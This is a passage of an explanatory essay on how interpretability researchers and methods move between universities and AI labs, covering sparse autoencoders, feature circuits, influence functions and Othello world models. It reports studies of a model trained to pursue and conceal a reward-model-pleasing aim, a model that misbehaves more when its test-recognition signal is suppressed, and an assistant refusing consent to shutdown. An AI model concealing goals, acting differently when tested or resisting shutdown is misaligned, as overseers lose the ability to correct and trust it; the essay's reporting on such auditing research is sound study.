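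Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* a few weeks later, on 4 October. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of several sizes on a one-layer Transformer with 512 MLP neurons. The dictionary they examined most closely had 4,096 entries, including features for Arabic script, Hebrew and DNA sequences. When the team held the Arabic feature at a high value, the model wrote Arabic.

They also found that features split as the dictionary grows. A dictionary with 512 entries had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer files as letters and digits. In the larger dictionary, this feature split into three, one of which responded only to base64 that decodes into ordinary text. This makes it hard to say how many features a model really has, because the count depends partly on the dictionary's size. But when the team trained a second model from a different random start, the features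 matched much better between the two models than the neurons did.

### Did anyone bring the autoencoder to Anthropic?

Bricken worked on sparsity throughout his doctorate and was a visiting researcher at Berkeley's Redwood Center for Theoretical Neuroscience, where he collaborated with Olshausen. With Olshausen and two others, he wrote *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* (Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2023). They found that networks trained on noisy images learned to keep most of their neurons switched off, even without a penalty for activity. The networks included autoencoders with 10,000 hidden neurons.

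In his dissertation, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (2025), Bricken writes that Anthropic's method for undoing superposition builds directly on research into how the brain represents images. He had worked with one of the founders of that research just before he joined Anthropic.

Even so, Bricken's move does not meet the test for traceable influence. He is not known to have used a sparse autoencoder to interpret a language model before he joined Anthropic, which was already considering the approach. *Toy Models of Superposition*, which does not list Bricken as an author, proposed searching for a larger set of directions after training and suggested sparse coding as a method. Sharkey's interim report was also public. Bricken's skill probably helped the team do the work faster and better, but papers don't record that kind of contribution.

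The near-simultaneous papers are also an example of two groups reaching the same result from shared sources. Both groups could draw on Anthropic's toy models, Sharkey's report and 27 years of sparse coding research. If Anthropic had never hired Bricken, language model researchers would still have had the method in September 2023.

Cunningham later joined Anthropic and co-wrote its 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* lists him as a co-author of that paper, along with Lindsey, Gurnee, Bricken and Turner. Because he and his new colleagues had all used sparse autoencoders before he arrived, his move also fails the test and looks more like selection.

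### Tamkin, Lindsey and Gurnee

Tamkin brought a method of his own, but Anthropic seems to have had little use for it. In *Codebook Features*, which appeared in October 2023, he and his co-authors changed the network itself. According to his FAR.AI profile, *Alex Tamkin*, each layer passes its activations through a bottleneck that turns them into a short list of learned codes. A code is either on or off, whereas an autoencoder's feature can vary in strength. That month he also co-authored *Towards Monosemanticity*, which has a section on why the team chose not to change the model's architecture. Anthropic's approach has the practical advantage that researchers can apply it to a finished model without retraining it.

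Lindsey came from a part of neuroscience in which researchers build computational models of recorded brain activity. His Krell Institute profile, from a fellowship he held at Columbia from 2019 to 2023, lists a talk comparing visual representations in primates with those in deep networks, so he was already studying both brains and artificial networks before he changed jobs. When asked in *AI "psychology," with Jack Lindsey* how studying animal brains had qualified him to study language models, Lindsey (2026) replied, "I'm not sure it does". He then said that researchers in both fields tend to ask how a behaviour arises from many simple units acting together.

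Lindsey changed fields because experiments on animals are limited. A neuroscientist can record only some of the neurons some of the time, and has to get the animal to do the task. With a language model, researchers can record every neuron and repeat a task as often as they like. Lindsey points out that they could also do this with an open model, but at Anthropic he can do it with Claude.

His background shows more in the questions he asks than in his methods. He leads what Anthropic calls its model psych team, and he compares its work to cognitive neuroscience, the study of how brain activity produces thought. The team studies topics such as personality, emotional reactions and whether a model can recognise that it is being tested. In one case, researchers turned off the internal signals a model used to recognise a test, and it misbehaved more often. A safety evaluation can therefore make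 a model look safer than it is if the model recognises the test.

Gurnee brought a statistical method from operations research into interpretability while he was still at MIT. An ordinary probe can use every neuron in a layer to predict a property, but Gurnee's sparse probes can use only k neurons, a number the researcher chooses. If a probe does well with k = 1, one neuron is more or less dedicated to the property, but if it needs k = 5, the property is spread across several neurons.

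Finding the best k neurons is hard because there are too many combinations to try them all. A layer with 3,072 neurons, as in GPT-2 small, has more than two quadrillion possible sets of five. Gurnee adapted methods for optimal sparse classification, a speciality of his supervisor, Dimitris Bertsimas. In his thesis, *Towards an Artificial Neuroscience* (Gurnee, 2025), he reports finding both dedicated neurons and concepts spread over several neurons in superposition. He also compared copies of a model trained from different random starts and found that only 1% to 5% of the neurons had a counterpart in the other copies.

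Gurnee writes that the probing results confirm predictions from toy models. This suggests that Anthropic's ideas reached MIT before he moved from MIT to Anthropic. He also had a personal link to Anthropic's methods through Nanda, who supervised him at MATS in the winter of 2022 to 2023. According to MATS's *Wes Gurnee*, he joined Anthropic after his doctorate and works there on finding circuits in frontier models. The 2025 *Biology* paper does this with transcoders that work across several layers, so it builds more directly on Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda's transcoder research than on Gurnee's research on sparse probes.

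### Engels and the days of the week

Most researchers had treated a feature as a single direction, and the autoencoder was built on that assumption. At MIT, Engels used the autoencoder to question it. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud, Gurnee and colleagues looked for features that need more than one dimension and cannot be split into simpler, independent ones.

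The days of the week show why such a feature might be useful to a model. If the model placed them along a line from Monday at 1 to Sunday at 7, Sunday and the following Monday would be six steps apart. On a circle, each day is about 51 degrees from the next, including from Sunday to Monday, and adding two days is always the same rotation. The group found that language models do arrange days and months in circles, and that changing the position on the circle changes the model's answer.

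In his thesis, *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, 2025), he also tested whether probes work better on autoencoder features than on the original activations under difficult conditions, such as scarce data and wrong labels. The features gave no improvement, which was one of several results that led to later doubts about autoencoders. He did this work with Kantamneni and other co-authors, including Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, both at DeepMind.

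DeepMind published a paper on probes for Gemini in January 2026, and Conmy lists Engels as its second author. Engels's future colleagues had helped write the earlier study that favoured probes, and everybody in the field knew how to train one, so he need not have brought a preference for probes to the company. The collaboration on that study probably does more to explain why DeepMind hired him than his hiring does to explain the later paper.

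### Sparse feature circuits

Marks took part in MATS in the summer of 2022 and received his PhD from Harvard in May 2023 for work in number theory. He then became a postdoc with David Bau at Northeastern because he hoped that understanding AI systems "will somehow help with aligning them to human values".

His best-known work there is *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), which he wrote with Can Rager, Eric Michaud, Yonatan Belinkov, Bau and Aaron Mueller. Earlier circuits consisted of attention heads or whole layers, which often do several things at once. Marks and his co-authors built circuits from autoencoder features, which are easier to describe in words.

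They begin by writing an activation h as

h = Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ + b + ε

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i, dᵢ is its direction, b is a constant, and ε is whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. They keep ε as a component of the circuit, so the parts always add up to the original activation and the model behaves exactly as before. It also shows how much of the computation the features don't explain.

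They then use attribution patching to estimate, from a gradient, how much each feature matters to an output measure m. Because a single gradient can be badly wrong, they also use a slower version, which averages the gradient over several points between the old value and the new one:

effect of feature i ≈ (zᵢ′ − zᵢ) × (average of ∂m/∂zᵢ along the way)

Suppose m = z² and the feature z changes from 0 to 4, so the true effect is 16. The gradient is 2z, which is 0 at the starting point, so ordinary attribution patching estimates no effect. At 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, the gradients are 1, 3, 5 and 7. Their average is 4, and multiplying it by the change in z, also 4, gives 16. The researchers keep the features whose estimated effect exceeds a threshold, and estimate the connections between them in a similar way.

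### Removing a bias without better data

The group used these circuits to correct a classifier that had learned the wrong thing. They trained it to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using data in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. A classifier can get every example in that data right by looking only at gender, so its accuracy there doesn't show whether it has done so.

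Their remedy was SHIFT, in which a person reads descriptions of the features in the classifier's circuit and marks those that have nothing to do with the task. The researchers then set these features to zero. A simple case shows how it works. Suppose the score for "nurse" is

2 × (female pronouns) + 1 × (patient care)

where each feature is 0 or 1, and the classifier answers "nurse" if the score is above 1.5. Female nurses score 3 and male professors score 0, so it makes no mistakes in training. On a balanced test, male nurses score 1 and female professors score 2, so both groups get the wrong label and accuracy is 50%.

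If a person marks the pronoun feature and the researchers switch it off, all nurses score 1 and all professors score 0. The remaining feature is the right one, but the cut-off is still 1.5, so the classifier labels everyone a professor and accuracy stays at 50%. Retraining on the same biased data, with the pronoun feature still off, moves the cut-off to between 0 and 1. Accuracy on the balanced test is then 100%, with no male nurses added to the training data.

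In the real experiment, SHIFT removed most of the classifier's reliance on gender, and retraining improved the result further. Its main weakness is that it relies on a person to judge the features. Gender is easy to recognise and plainly irrelevant to the task, but other unwanted cues may be harder to spot or may overlap with legitimate ones. Karvonen, Rager and co-authors including Marks and Nanda later turned SHIFT into an automatic test of autoencoder quality, with a language model in place of the human judge.

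### Searching a model for a hidden objective

By March 2025 Marks was at Anthropic, where he led a study of a much harder version of this problem. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue an aim without disclosing it, then asked other researchers to identify it. Bricken and Lindsey were co-authors.

The aim was to please reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The team wrote documents describing 52 invented quirks of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and trained the language model on them. They then rewarded it for exploiting most of these quirks. It also exploited some that it had only read about, which suggested that it had learned the general aim. Finally, they trained it to conceal the aim when asked about it.

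Four teams had three days to investigate the model, knowing only that something was wrong with it. Three teams had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read the replies, did not.

The successful teams used several methods, including sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke revealing behaviour. Autoencoders helped because a feature related to reward models could be active even when the model's answer did not mention them. But the training data contained documents about the reward models' quirks, so a team could also find the aim by searching for the right text. Because there were only four teams and they differed in many ways, the result is stronger evidence that access matters than that autoencoders are useful. It is also easier to find an aim that somebody has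 planted than to establish that an ordinary model has none.

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had been using the autoencoder since 2023, so Marks did not need to bring it with him. He is not an author of the *Biology* paper, which traced circuits of features in one of Anthropic's own models, and his colleagues could have learned from *Sparse Feature Circuits* by reading it.

There is better evidence that Marks brought a research priority with him. In April 2024, while he was still with Bau, he published a post called *Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers*, which argued that interpretability should be able to tell apart two models that behave alike but for different reasons. He used the professors and nurses as his example. At Anthropic he leads the Cognitive Oversight team, which, according to MATS's *Samuel Marks*, aims to judge AI systems by whether the processes behind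 their behaviour are suspicious, even when the behaviour itself looks good. This aim closely matches what he argued before the move. Anthropic already had reasons to care about deceptive models, so he can't have introduced the worry, but he does seem to have brought a specific way of working on it.

### What former students study now

Several of these researchers now study what a model represents internally but leaves out of its answer. Lindsey's favourite example is a rhyming couplet in which Claude was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Representations of "rabbit" and "habit", another possible rhyme, were already active before Claude wrote the first word of its line. The *Biology* paper, which Lindsey and Gurnee led, describes this as planning.

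Gurnee and colleagues followed in July 2026 with a paper on verbalizable representations, the internal contents that a model could put into words. Nanda has worked on a closely related question. WorkspaceBench, a set of tests on his Alignment Forum page, measures how well a tool can translate activations into text. It focuses on the intermediate results that a model uses to reach an answer, which the benchmark's creators call the model's global workspace. For example, a model asked for the capital of the state that contains the Space Needle may first represent "Washington" and then answer "Olympia". A good tool should report "Washington", although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. The benchmark has 3,356 questions in 27 groups.

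This is quite different from Gurnee's doctoral research, in which he chose a concept and searched for the neurons that represented it. A tool that produces text could reveal concepts nobody had thought to look for. But if the tool is a language model, it may produce a plausible but wrong description, so questions with known answers are useful for checking it.

Others have moved away from interpretability. Bricken is now on Anthropic's Alignment Science team and works on getting Claude to audit models automatically, according to The Transmitter's *Trenton Bricken*. Engels studies how the later stages of training affect a model's behaviour. Turner still works on the original method, and in June 2026 he edited a report for Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) on a new kind of autoencoder.

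### Do the labs drain the universities?

Losing a senior student hurts a university group, and if enough of them leave, there will be fewer professors to train the next generation. In the acknowledgements of his dissertation, Bricken thanks his supervisor, Gabriel Kreiman, for supporting him even when his plans were not what was best for the laboratory, such as when he turned down a National Science Foundation fellowship to take the residency at Anthropic.

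The demand is large. In April 2024, Anthropic advertised for an interpretability team manager, offering $320,000 to $485,000 a year and mentioning "a period of significant expansion". Lindsey guessed in April 2026 that the whole company had grown about tenfold in the two years since he joined.

National figures are less alarming. Stanford HAI found that a smaller share of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2024 than in 2022. But this figure covers all of AI and would probably miss most of the six people in the table. Bricken's doctorate was in systems biology, Lindsey's in neuroscience, Marks's in mathematics and Gurnee's in operations research, while Engels left without one. Only Tamkin clearly had the kind of doctorate it counts. Interpretability could be losing many students even while the share of all new AI PhDs going into industry falls.

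A sharp drop in publishing after researchers move to companies would be a real loss to universities, but this finding is also about AI in general, and interpretability may be different. A bibliographic database's entry for Jack Lindsey lists at least six preprints from the first four months of 2026. He leads a team and has many co-authors, so this is not a fair measure of one person's output, but he has not stopped publishing.

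Universities have also benefited from these careers. Marks spent his most productive period as a postdoc in Bau's group and brought in collaborators from MATS. Together they wrote *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues), which tests autoencoders on models trained to play board games. Researchers know where every piece is, so they can check whether the features capture it, which they can't do with ordinary text. Marks also wrote a survey with Bau, Belinkov and others. They finished a first version in 2024, and a journal published the survey in March 2026, after Marks had left.

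Former students also mentor new ones, and Bricken, Lindsey, Marks and Engels have all done so at MATS. Engels offers fellows one or two hours of individual supervision a week (MATS, *Joshua Engels*). He asks for people who have already led a research project, many of whom will have learned to do so at a university.

The autoencoder may also benefit neuroscience. Bricken expects it to work on recordings from real brains, where a neuron can also respond to several unrelated things, and mentions new collaborations to try it. Harvard's Kempner Institute described a similar study that uses a special kind of sparse autoencoder. Its researchers built on several years of their own work, so they would probably have done the study even if Bricken had not gone to Anthropic.

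These gains don't all go to the groups that lost people. Anyone can read a lab's papers or find the code for Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, through Marks's announcement. Kreiman's laboratory benefits no more from these than a group that never lost a student. A professor whose former student keeps writing papers with the group comes closer to making up for the loss, but that depends on the new employer and how much time the job leaves.

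## Lab researchers in faculty posts, and people with two affiliations, to 2026

Harvard appointed Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg professors of computer science while they were leading PAIR (People + AI Research), a Google research team they had founded to make AI systems easier to use and understand. Wattenberg was due to start in autumn 2021 and Viégas in spring 2022, according to Harvard SEAS's *Trailblazing visualization experts join Harvard faculty*.

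Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas run a laboratory together at Harvard, but neither has left Google. In *Martin Wattenberg*, he calls himself a part-time member of PAIR, which is now part of Google DeepMind. The Kempner Institute's *Fernanda Viégas* describes her as both a Principal Scientist at Google and a Harvard professor. David Bau spent a year in their laboratory.

### Four more people with two posts

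| Researcher | University | Company role | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin Wattenberg | Harvard | Part-time member of PAIR, Google DeepMind | Company |
| Fernanda Viégas | Harvard | Principal Scientist, Google | Company |
| Roger Grosse | Toronto | Member of Technical Staff, Anthropic | University |
| Ellie Pavlick | Brown | Research Scientist, Google DeepMind | Unclear |
| Mor Geva | Tel Aviv | Visiting Researcher, Google Research | Company, as a postdoc |
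| John Hewitt | Columbia | Visiting Researcher, Google DeepMind | Company |

Geva earned her doctorate at Tel Aviv University and returned there as a professor after postdoctoral work at Google DeepMind and the Allen Institute for AI, according to the university's *Dr. Mor Geva* page. She studies how language models work internally, but some of her work with Google is on other topics. One paper listed on Google Research's *Mor Geva* page proposes a fairer way to grade factual answers, so that a model gets credit for "1961" as well as "August 4, 1961" when asked for Barack Obama's date of birth.

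Pavlick's page, *Ellie Pavlick*, describes a laboratory at Brown that compares how people and language models understand language. The page still calls her an assistant professor, while Brown University's *Ellie Pavlick* calls her an associate professor, so its mention of Google DeepMind may also be out of date. Google Research's *Ellie Pavlick* confirms that she has worked for both Brown and Google DeepMind. The Google page includes a paper on how retraining BERT from a different random start can lead researchers to substantially different conclusions about it, a problem for anyone who studies a single model. Repeated training runs are expensive, which is one reason for a professor to do such work with a company.

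Hewitt's case is the most recent. His CV lists internships at Google AI from 2020 to 2021 and at DeepMind in 2022, both during his doctorate at Stanford. He became a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind in August 2024 and a professor at Columbia in autumn 2025.

Hewitt's description of his work changed over that time. On the Stanford page where he announced the Columbia job (*John Hewitt*), he said he was broadly interested in how models learn language without supervision. On his Columbia page, he puts "safety, control, and efficacy" first. He may have picked up this priority at DeepMind, but many people who study language models began to talk more about safety in the same years.

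In 2025 he also argued, with his Google colleagues Robert Geirhos and Been Kim, that our existing vocabulary is not enough to understand AI. The three of them and Oyvind Tafjord then taught a model new words, partly to control it and partly so that it could explain them. He could continue this work at Columbia, but there is no clear sign yet that he has. His first two papers with Columbia students are about how reasoning models recall facts and about hidden signals in training data. His group is also very new. Columbia University's *John's As-Yet Unnamed Lab* lists one doctoral student, who started in 2025, and several undergraduates and master's students.

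Other people with two posts work mainly for the company. Kim Stachenfeld is a staff research scientist at Google DeepMind and an adjunct assistant professor of neuroscience at Columbia, according to The Transmitter. Adjunct posts usually involve some teaching or advising but no tenure, so they are easier to combine with a full-time job.

### How a post on both sides works

Professors agree the terms with each employer and seldom publish them. Their job titles give only a rough idea of how much time they spend at the company. "Part-time member" suggests a fixed share of the week, but "visiting researcher" could mean anything from a few hours a month to a full year.

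North American universities commonly let full-time professors spend about one day a week on outside work if they report it. Professors who want to do more usually need a reduced appointment or a leave of absence. Grosse may have had both, one after the other. In April 2024, the Vector Institute's page *Roger Grosse* listed him as "On leave" from the Toronto research institute, which he had helped to found. The institute had removed the note by June 2026. Neither version of the page shows how he divided his time, or whether Anthropic was the reason for the leave.

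A professor's contract with a company does not cover the professor's students. Students who need the company's models or data have to sign their own agreements, often as interns. They also need to publish to graduate, so their supervisor has to find out before the project starts whether the company could delay a paper.

Both employers may also have a claim to the results. A company usually owns what its staff invent as part of their job, and a university usually has rights to inventions that made substantial use of its money or equipment. These claims can conflict when a professor works on the same question in both places. The simplest solution is for the professor to work on a different project for each employer, but this leaves less chance to use ideas from one job in the other.

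Outside funders also support Grosse's research on AI safety while he works for a company that sells AI. He has held a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, part of a national research programme, since 2017, and CIFAR's *Roger Grosse* records its renewal in 2023. Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* lists him as a 2024 senior fellow for a project on alignment and names both of his employers. Disclosing both jobs lets readers take the conflict of interest into account but doesn't remove it.

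The main scientific benefit of a second post at a company is access to its private models. Grosse and two of his students used such models at Anthropic in 2023.

### What influence functions measure

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) is about which training examples led a model to produce an answer, whereas most interpretability research is about which parts of the model produced it. The researchers wanted to know how a model's answer would change if its training data contained one more copy of a particular passage. Testing this directly would mean adding the passage and retraining the model, which would take far too much computation to do for millions of passages.

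An influence function estimates the result without retraining. Statisticians introduced the idea in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. The influence of a training example z on some measure f of the model's output is

I = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

where θ stands for the model's weights and L(z, θ) is its loss on the example. The symbol ∇ means the gradient, taken here with respect to the weights. H, called the Hessian, is a matrix that describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. Dividing I by the number of training examples, N, gives the estimated change in f.

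The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient of the loss, with its minus sign, shows which way the new example pushes the weights. H⁻¹ shrinks that push where the rest of the data hold the weights firmly in place. The gradient of f then converts the resulting change in the weights into a change in the output.

Suppose a model has one weight, θ, and predicts the same number every time. Its loss on an example x is ½(θ − x)², and the training data are 1, 2 and 3, so the best value of θ is their average, 2. For this loss, H is 1. A fourth example, 6, has gradient 2 − 6 = −4. Taking f to be θ itself, the influence is −1 × 1 × (−4) = 4, and dividing by 3 gives an estimated rise of 1.33. The average of the four numbers is 3, so the real rise is 1. The estimate is poor because adding one example to three is a big change. With 300 examples that average 2, the estimated and real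 rises are both about 0.013.

### Making the calculation small enough

For a model with 52 billion weights, H would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. The usual method avoids writing H out, but it can take thousands of steps for every question, and each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient. Before 2023 the largest model anyone had studied with influence functions was an image model with 300 million weights.

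Grosse had helped to invent a shortcut for a different purpose. In 2015 he and James Martens published K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature), a way to use information about curvature to train networks faster. It replaces H with a closely related matrix, G, and then makes two simplifying assumptions. One is that the layers don't interact, so each has its own smaller matrix. The other is that, within a layer, the inputs are independent of the gradients at its outputs. The matrix for the layer is then

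G ≈ A ⊗ S

where A describes how the inputs vary, S describes how the output gradients vary, and ⊗ means that every entry of A multiplies the whole of S.

A layer with two inputs and two outputs has four weights. If the inputs have average squares of 4 and 1, the output gradients have average squares of 1 and 9, and nothing is correlated, the curvatures for the four weights are 4 × 1, 4 × 9, 1 × 1 and 1 × 9, or 4, 36, 1 and 9. To invert G, we only need to invert A and S, since 1/36 is 1/4 × 1/9. The savings grow quickly with layer size. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so G has a trillion entries, but A and S have only two million between them.

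The 2023 study used EK-FAC, a refinement that other researchers published in 2018. It keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but measures the curvature along each one instead of relying on the product. If the second curvature in the example were 30, EK-FAC would use 30 and not 36. Grosse and his co-authors also added a small constant to every curvature, because dividing by a number close to zero would produce enormous influences.

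In tests on small networks and on a language model with 810 million weights, EK-FAC was about as accurate as the slow method, took far less time, and was clearly more accurate than ignoring curvature. Large networks don't settle at a single best set of weights, so the original question about retraining has no clean answer. The team therefore measured accuracy against the effect of adding an example while keeping the model close to its present weights and outputs, a standard that Juhan Bae and colleagues had proposed in 2022.

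### What Grosse and his students found

They studied four Anthropic research models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion weights. For most questions they searched at least 10 million passages of training text, only a fraction of the total.

One question concerned an AI assistant that had refused to consent to being shut down. In the smallest model, the most influential passages were about bishops or Israeli politics and only shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing". In the largest, the most influential passage was a science fiction scene in which a computer called Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and the next described a man close to death in a desert. Larger models seemed to draw more on a passage's meaning than on its wording.

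Influence was concentrated, but it was spread over more than a handful of passages, so the models were not simply copying a few documents. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the question. None of the eight questions plotted had a single passage with an influence as high as 1, which would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7.

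The most surprising result was that a training passage's influence depended on word order. The team invented a fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and wrote training passages about it. A passage strongly influenced the answer "Zorald Pfaff" if the name came after the description. With the name first, the influence fell sharply, and deleting the description made no further difference. Order also mattered in translation. A passage of English followed by Mandarin had an influence of 0.116 on an English-to-Mandarin answer, compared with 0.030 for the same text in the opposite order and 0.020 for the Mandarin alone.

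Grosse and colleagues suggest that a model processes input words in its lower layers and predicts upcoming words in its upper ones, so a name learned in one set of layers is not learned in the other. They add that influence functions describe small changes to a finished model, so a model might still learn to reverse facts over a full training run.

The study was also limited to the weights in MLP layers and to models before the final training that turns them into assistants. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Li, Zhao and colleagues at Singapore Management University later found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They blamed approximation errors, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged and, more fundamentally, that a change in a model's weights need not produce a matching change in its behaviour. Using an influence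 score to identify the passage that caused an answer is therefore risky. The word-order result is less affected because it rests on a consistent difference between passages with the same content.

The study also involves a conflict of interest. It concluded that the assistant's talk of survival was probably imitation and not sophisticated planning, which is reassuring for the company that built the assistant. The evidence supports this conclusion, but outsiders could not repeat the experiment on the same models, and an author's university affiliation doesn't make up for that.

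### Did the method come from Toronto?

Grosse's K-FAC work is one of the clearest cases of a researcher bringing a method into a lab. He published it in 2015, six years before Anthropic was founded. The 2023 paper lists three core research contributors, Grosse, Bae and Cem Anil, all with Toronto affiliations. It credits the 2015 work and is, by its own account, the first to use EK-FAC for influence functions. Anthropic supplied the models and much of the engineering, with Nelson Elhage as the core infrastructure contributor.

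K-FAC had been public for eight years, since 2015, but researchers had used it mostly to speed up training. Nobody had applied influence functions to a model even a hundredth the size of Anthropic's largest. Anthropic probably succeeded because the people working on it knew the approximation well.

The work also continued beyond one paper. Grosse still says his job on Anthropic's Alignment Science team focuses on training data attribution, which means finding the training examples behind a model's behaviour. Anil joined the same team after finishing his doctorate under Grosse and Geoffrey Hinton, so a joint post had become a route from the university group to a permanent job.

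It is harder to tell where Grosse's concern about safety came from. In the Future of Life Institute's profile *Roger Grosse*, he wrote that machines smarter than people were likely within a few decades and that a good outcome depended on preparing well in advance. He planned to work on safety as much as he could. He was still an assistant professor then, so he held this view before his promotion, but the profile is undated and may not predate his first work with Anthropic. Selection is the more likely explanation, meaning that he was already concerned about safety when he began that work.

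### A model that learnt Othello

The influence study needed a company's models, while Harvard's best-known interpretability study of the same period could be done with a board game and a network of roughly 25 million weights. The largest Anthropic model in the influence study was about 2,000 times that size.

For *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins, Viégas, Wattenberg, Bau and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT model on 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board and turn over lines of the opponent's discs by trapping them between two of their own. The training data listed only the squares played, such as "C4", with no description of the board, the colours or the rules.

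The model's top choice was an illegal move 93% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time afterwards. To check that it had not memorised the games, the group trained another copy without any games that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible. On games it had never seen, that copy chose an illegal move 0.02% of the time.

To test whether the model kept track of the board, the group then used probes to predict from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe, which can only multiply the activations by fixed numbers and add them up, was wrong more than 20% of the time at every layer, not much better than its error rate of about 27% to 29% on an untrained network. A probe with an extra layer, which can combine activations in more complicated ways, reduced the error to 1.7%. Li and his co-authors concluded that the model represented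 the board, but not in a simple linear form.

They also tested whether the model used this information. They adjusted its activations until the probe's output indicated that one disc had changed colour, and the model switched to moves that were legal on the altered board. They used these interventions to make "latent saliency maps", which show how much each disc affects a prediction. Viégas and Wattenberg had co-written a Google paper on saliency maps in 2017, but such maps were so common by 2022 that this is very weak evidence of Google's influence.

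### Nanda's simpler answer

Neel Nanda suspected that the researchers had trained the probe to detect the wrong feature. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) uses a linear probe that classifies each disc as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of as black or white. This probe reached up to 99.6% accuracy. On the same model, a linear probe for black and white reached 75.0%, and the more complicated probe reached 98.7%.

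A small calculation shows why the wording matters so much. Let r be 1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let t be 1 when Black is the current player and −1 when White is. The disc is black whenever r × t = 1. A linear probe can compute only a score of the form

w₁r + w₂t + b

and would need a positive score for black discs and a negative one for white discs. The two black cases are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and their scores add up to 2b. The two white cases are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and theirs add up to 2b as well. The first total would have to be positive and the second negative, which is impossible. If the probe only has to report "mine" or "yours", it can read r directly.

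This made it much easier to change the model's representation of the board. The Harvard group had needed repeated small adjustments, while Nanda and his co-authors just added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations at each layer. Without any intervention, the model's predictions contained an average of 2.72 errors when judged against the altered board. The original method cut this to 0.12, and adding the direction cut it to 0.10. They could also remove a disc by adding the "empty" direction.

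The model's representation of the board does not explain everything it does. From about the middle of the game, the model often computed the legal moves in a layer before the one where it computed the full board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model also uses simpler rules near the end, when almost any empty square is a legal move.

Wattenberg's two jobs probably don't explain why the two Othello studies fit together well. Li's group released the trained model and code, and Nanda's team used that model with his own library, TransformerLens. His way of breaking down activations came from his time at Anthropic. The joint paper therefore brought a lab's methods to a Harvard professor through collaboration, and Google had no visible part in it. Researchers elsewhere could follow up the work just as easily. At the University of Copenhagen, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the test on seven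 language models in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* and reported that all seven had learnt the layout of the board.

### How to read two affiliations on a paper

Both Othello papers and the 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues list Wattenberg only under Harvard. The review also lists Geva only under Tel Aviv. Authors often name only the employer for whom they did the work, so a single affiliation doesn't rule out a second job. The joint Othello paper lists Nanda as "Independent", although according to 80,000 Hours he joined DeepMind the year before. He may have done the research before he started there or in his own time.

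Two affiliations on a paper are just as ambiguous. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues listed Belinda Z. Li under MIT and Anthropic. If she holds a joint post, both names should appear on her papers for several years, and each institution would normally have a page for her. If she visited Anthropic or did an internship there, her later papers should name the company only if they are about that work. If she changed jobs, her papers should switch from naming only MIT to naming only Anthropic, with a few in between naming both. The listing fits all three explanations, so it should not count as a dual appointment without a dated CV or a statement from her or an employer.

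Often, neither of a researcher's two affiliations is a frontier lab. The same survey also lists as authors Yu Zhao, under Oxford and Edinburgh, and Yoshua Bengio, under Mila, the Montreal research institute, and LawZero, a non-profit.

Even a dated CV can mislead. Andreas's CV, *Jacob Andreas*, lists jobs at Microsoft from 2018 to 2024 and a professorship at MIT that began in 2019, so he clearly held both at once. His list of MIT jobs has a gap between 2020 and 2023, but the CV also lists a named MIT chair that he held throughout those years. The gap is therefore almost certainly a mistake, not a sign that he left the university and came back.

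### Are moves into universities rarer than hires?

Interpretability researchers who leave a frontier lab for a university and keep no role at the lab are probably rare, although nobody has counted them. Of the six people in the table, Wattenberg, Viégas, Geva and Hewitt became professors after working at Google, and all four have kept a role there or later taken one up. Bau left Google completely, but he left as an engineer and became a student before he became a professor.

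The number of jobs helps to explain the difference. A lab can hire several people for one team in a year, while a computer science department may not appoint anyone in interpretability for a decade. Lab researchers who moved to a university full-time would also give up a much higher salary and access to their company's best models. A joint post lets them avoid most of these losses, which may be why it is so common among the professors who came from companies.

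The public record probably makes moves into universities look more common than they are. Universities announce new professors, who then keep public pages to attract students. But when a doctoral student joins a lab, the only public sign may be a new affiliation on their next paper.

Even a few such moves can have a large effect. Hewitt plans to admit about four doctoral students for autumn 2027. If they stay for five years, what he learnt at Google DeepMind could shape their research into the 2030s, even if they never work for a company.

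## 2025 to 2026: Lab fellowships, shared tools and start-ups

Researchers can also work with a lab for a few months without taking a job there or leaving their university. Anthropic opened such a fellowship in 2025, and OpenAI followed in 2026. In the same period, Anthropic's fellows and several outside groups built tools that let anyone use one of the company's main interpretability methods on public models.

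### The Anthropic Fellows Program

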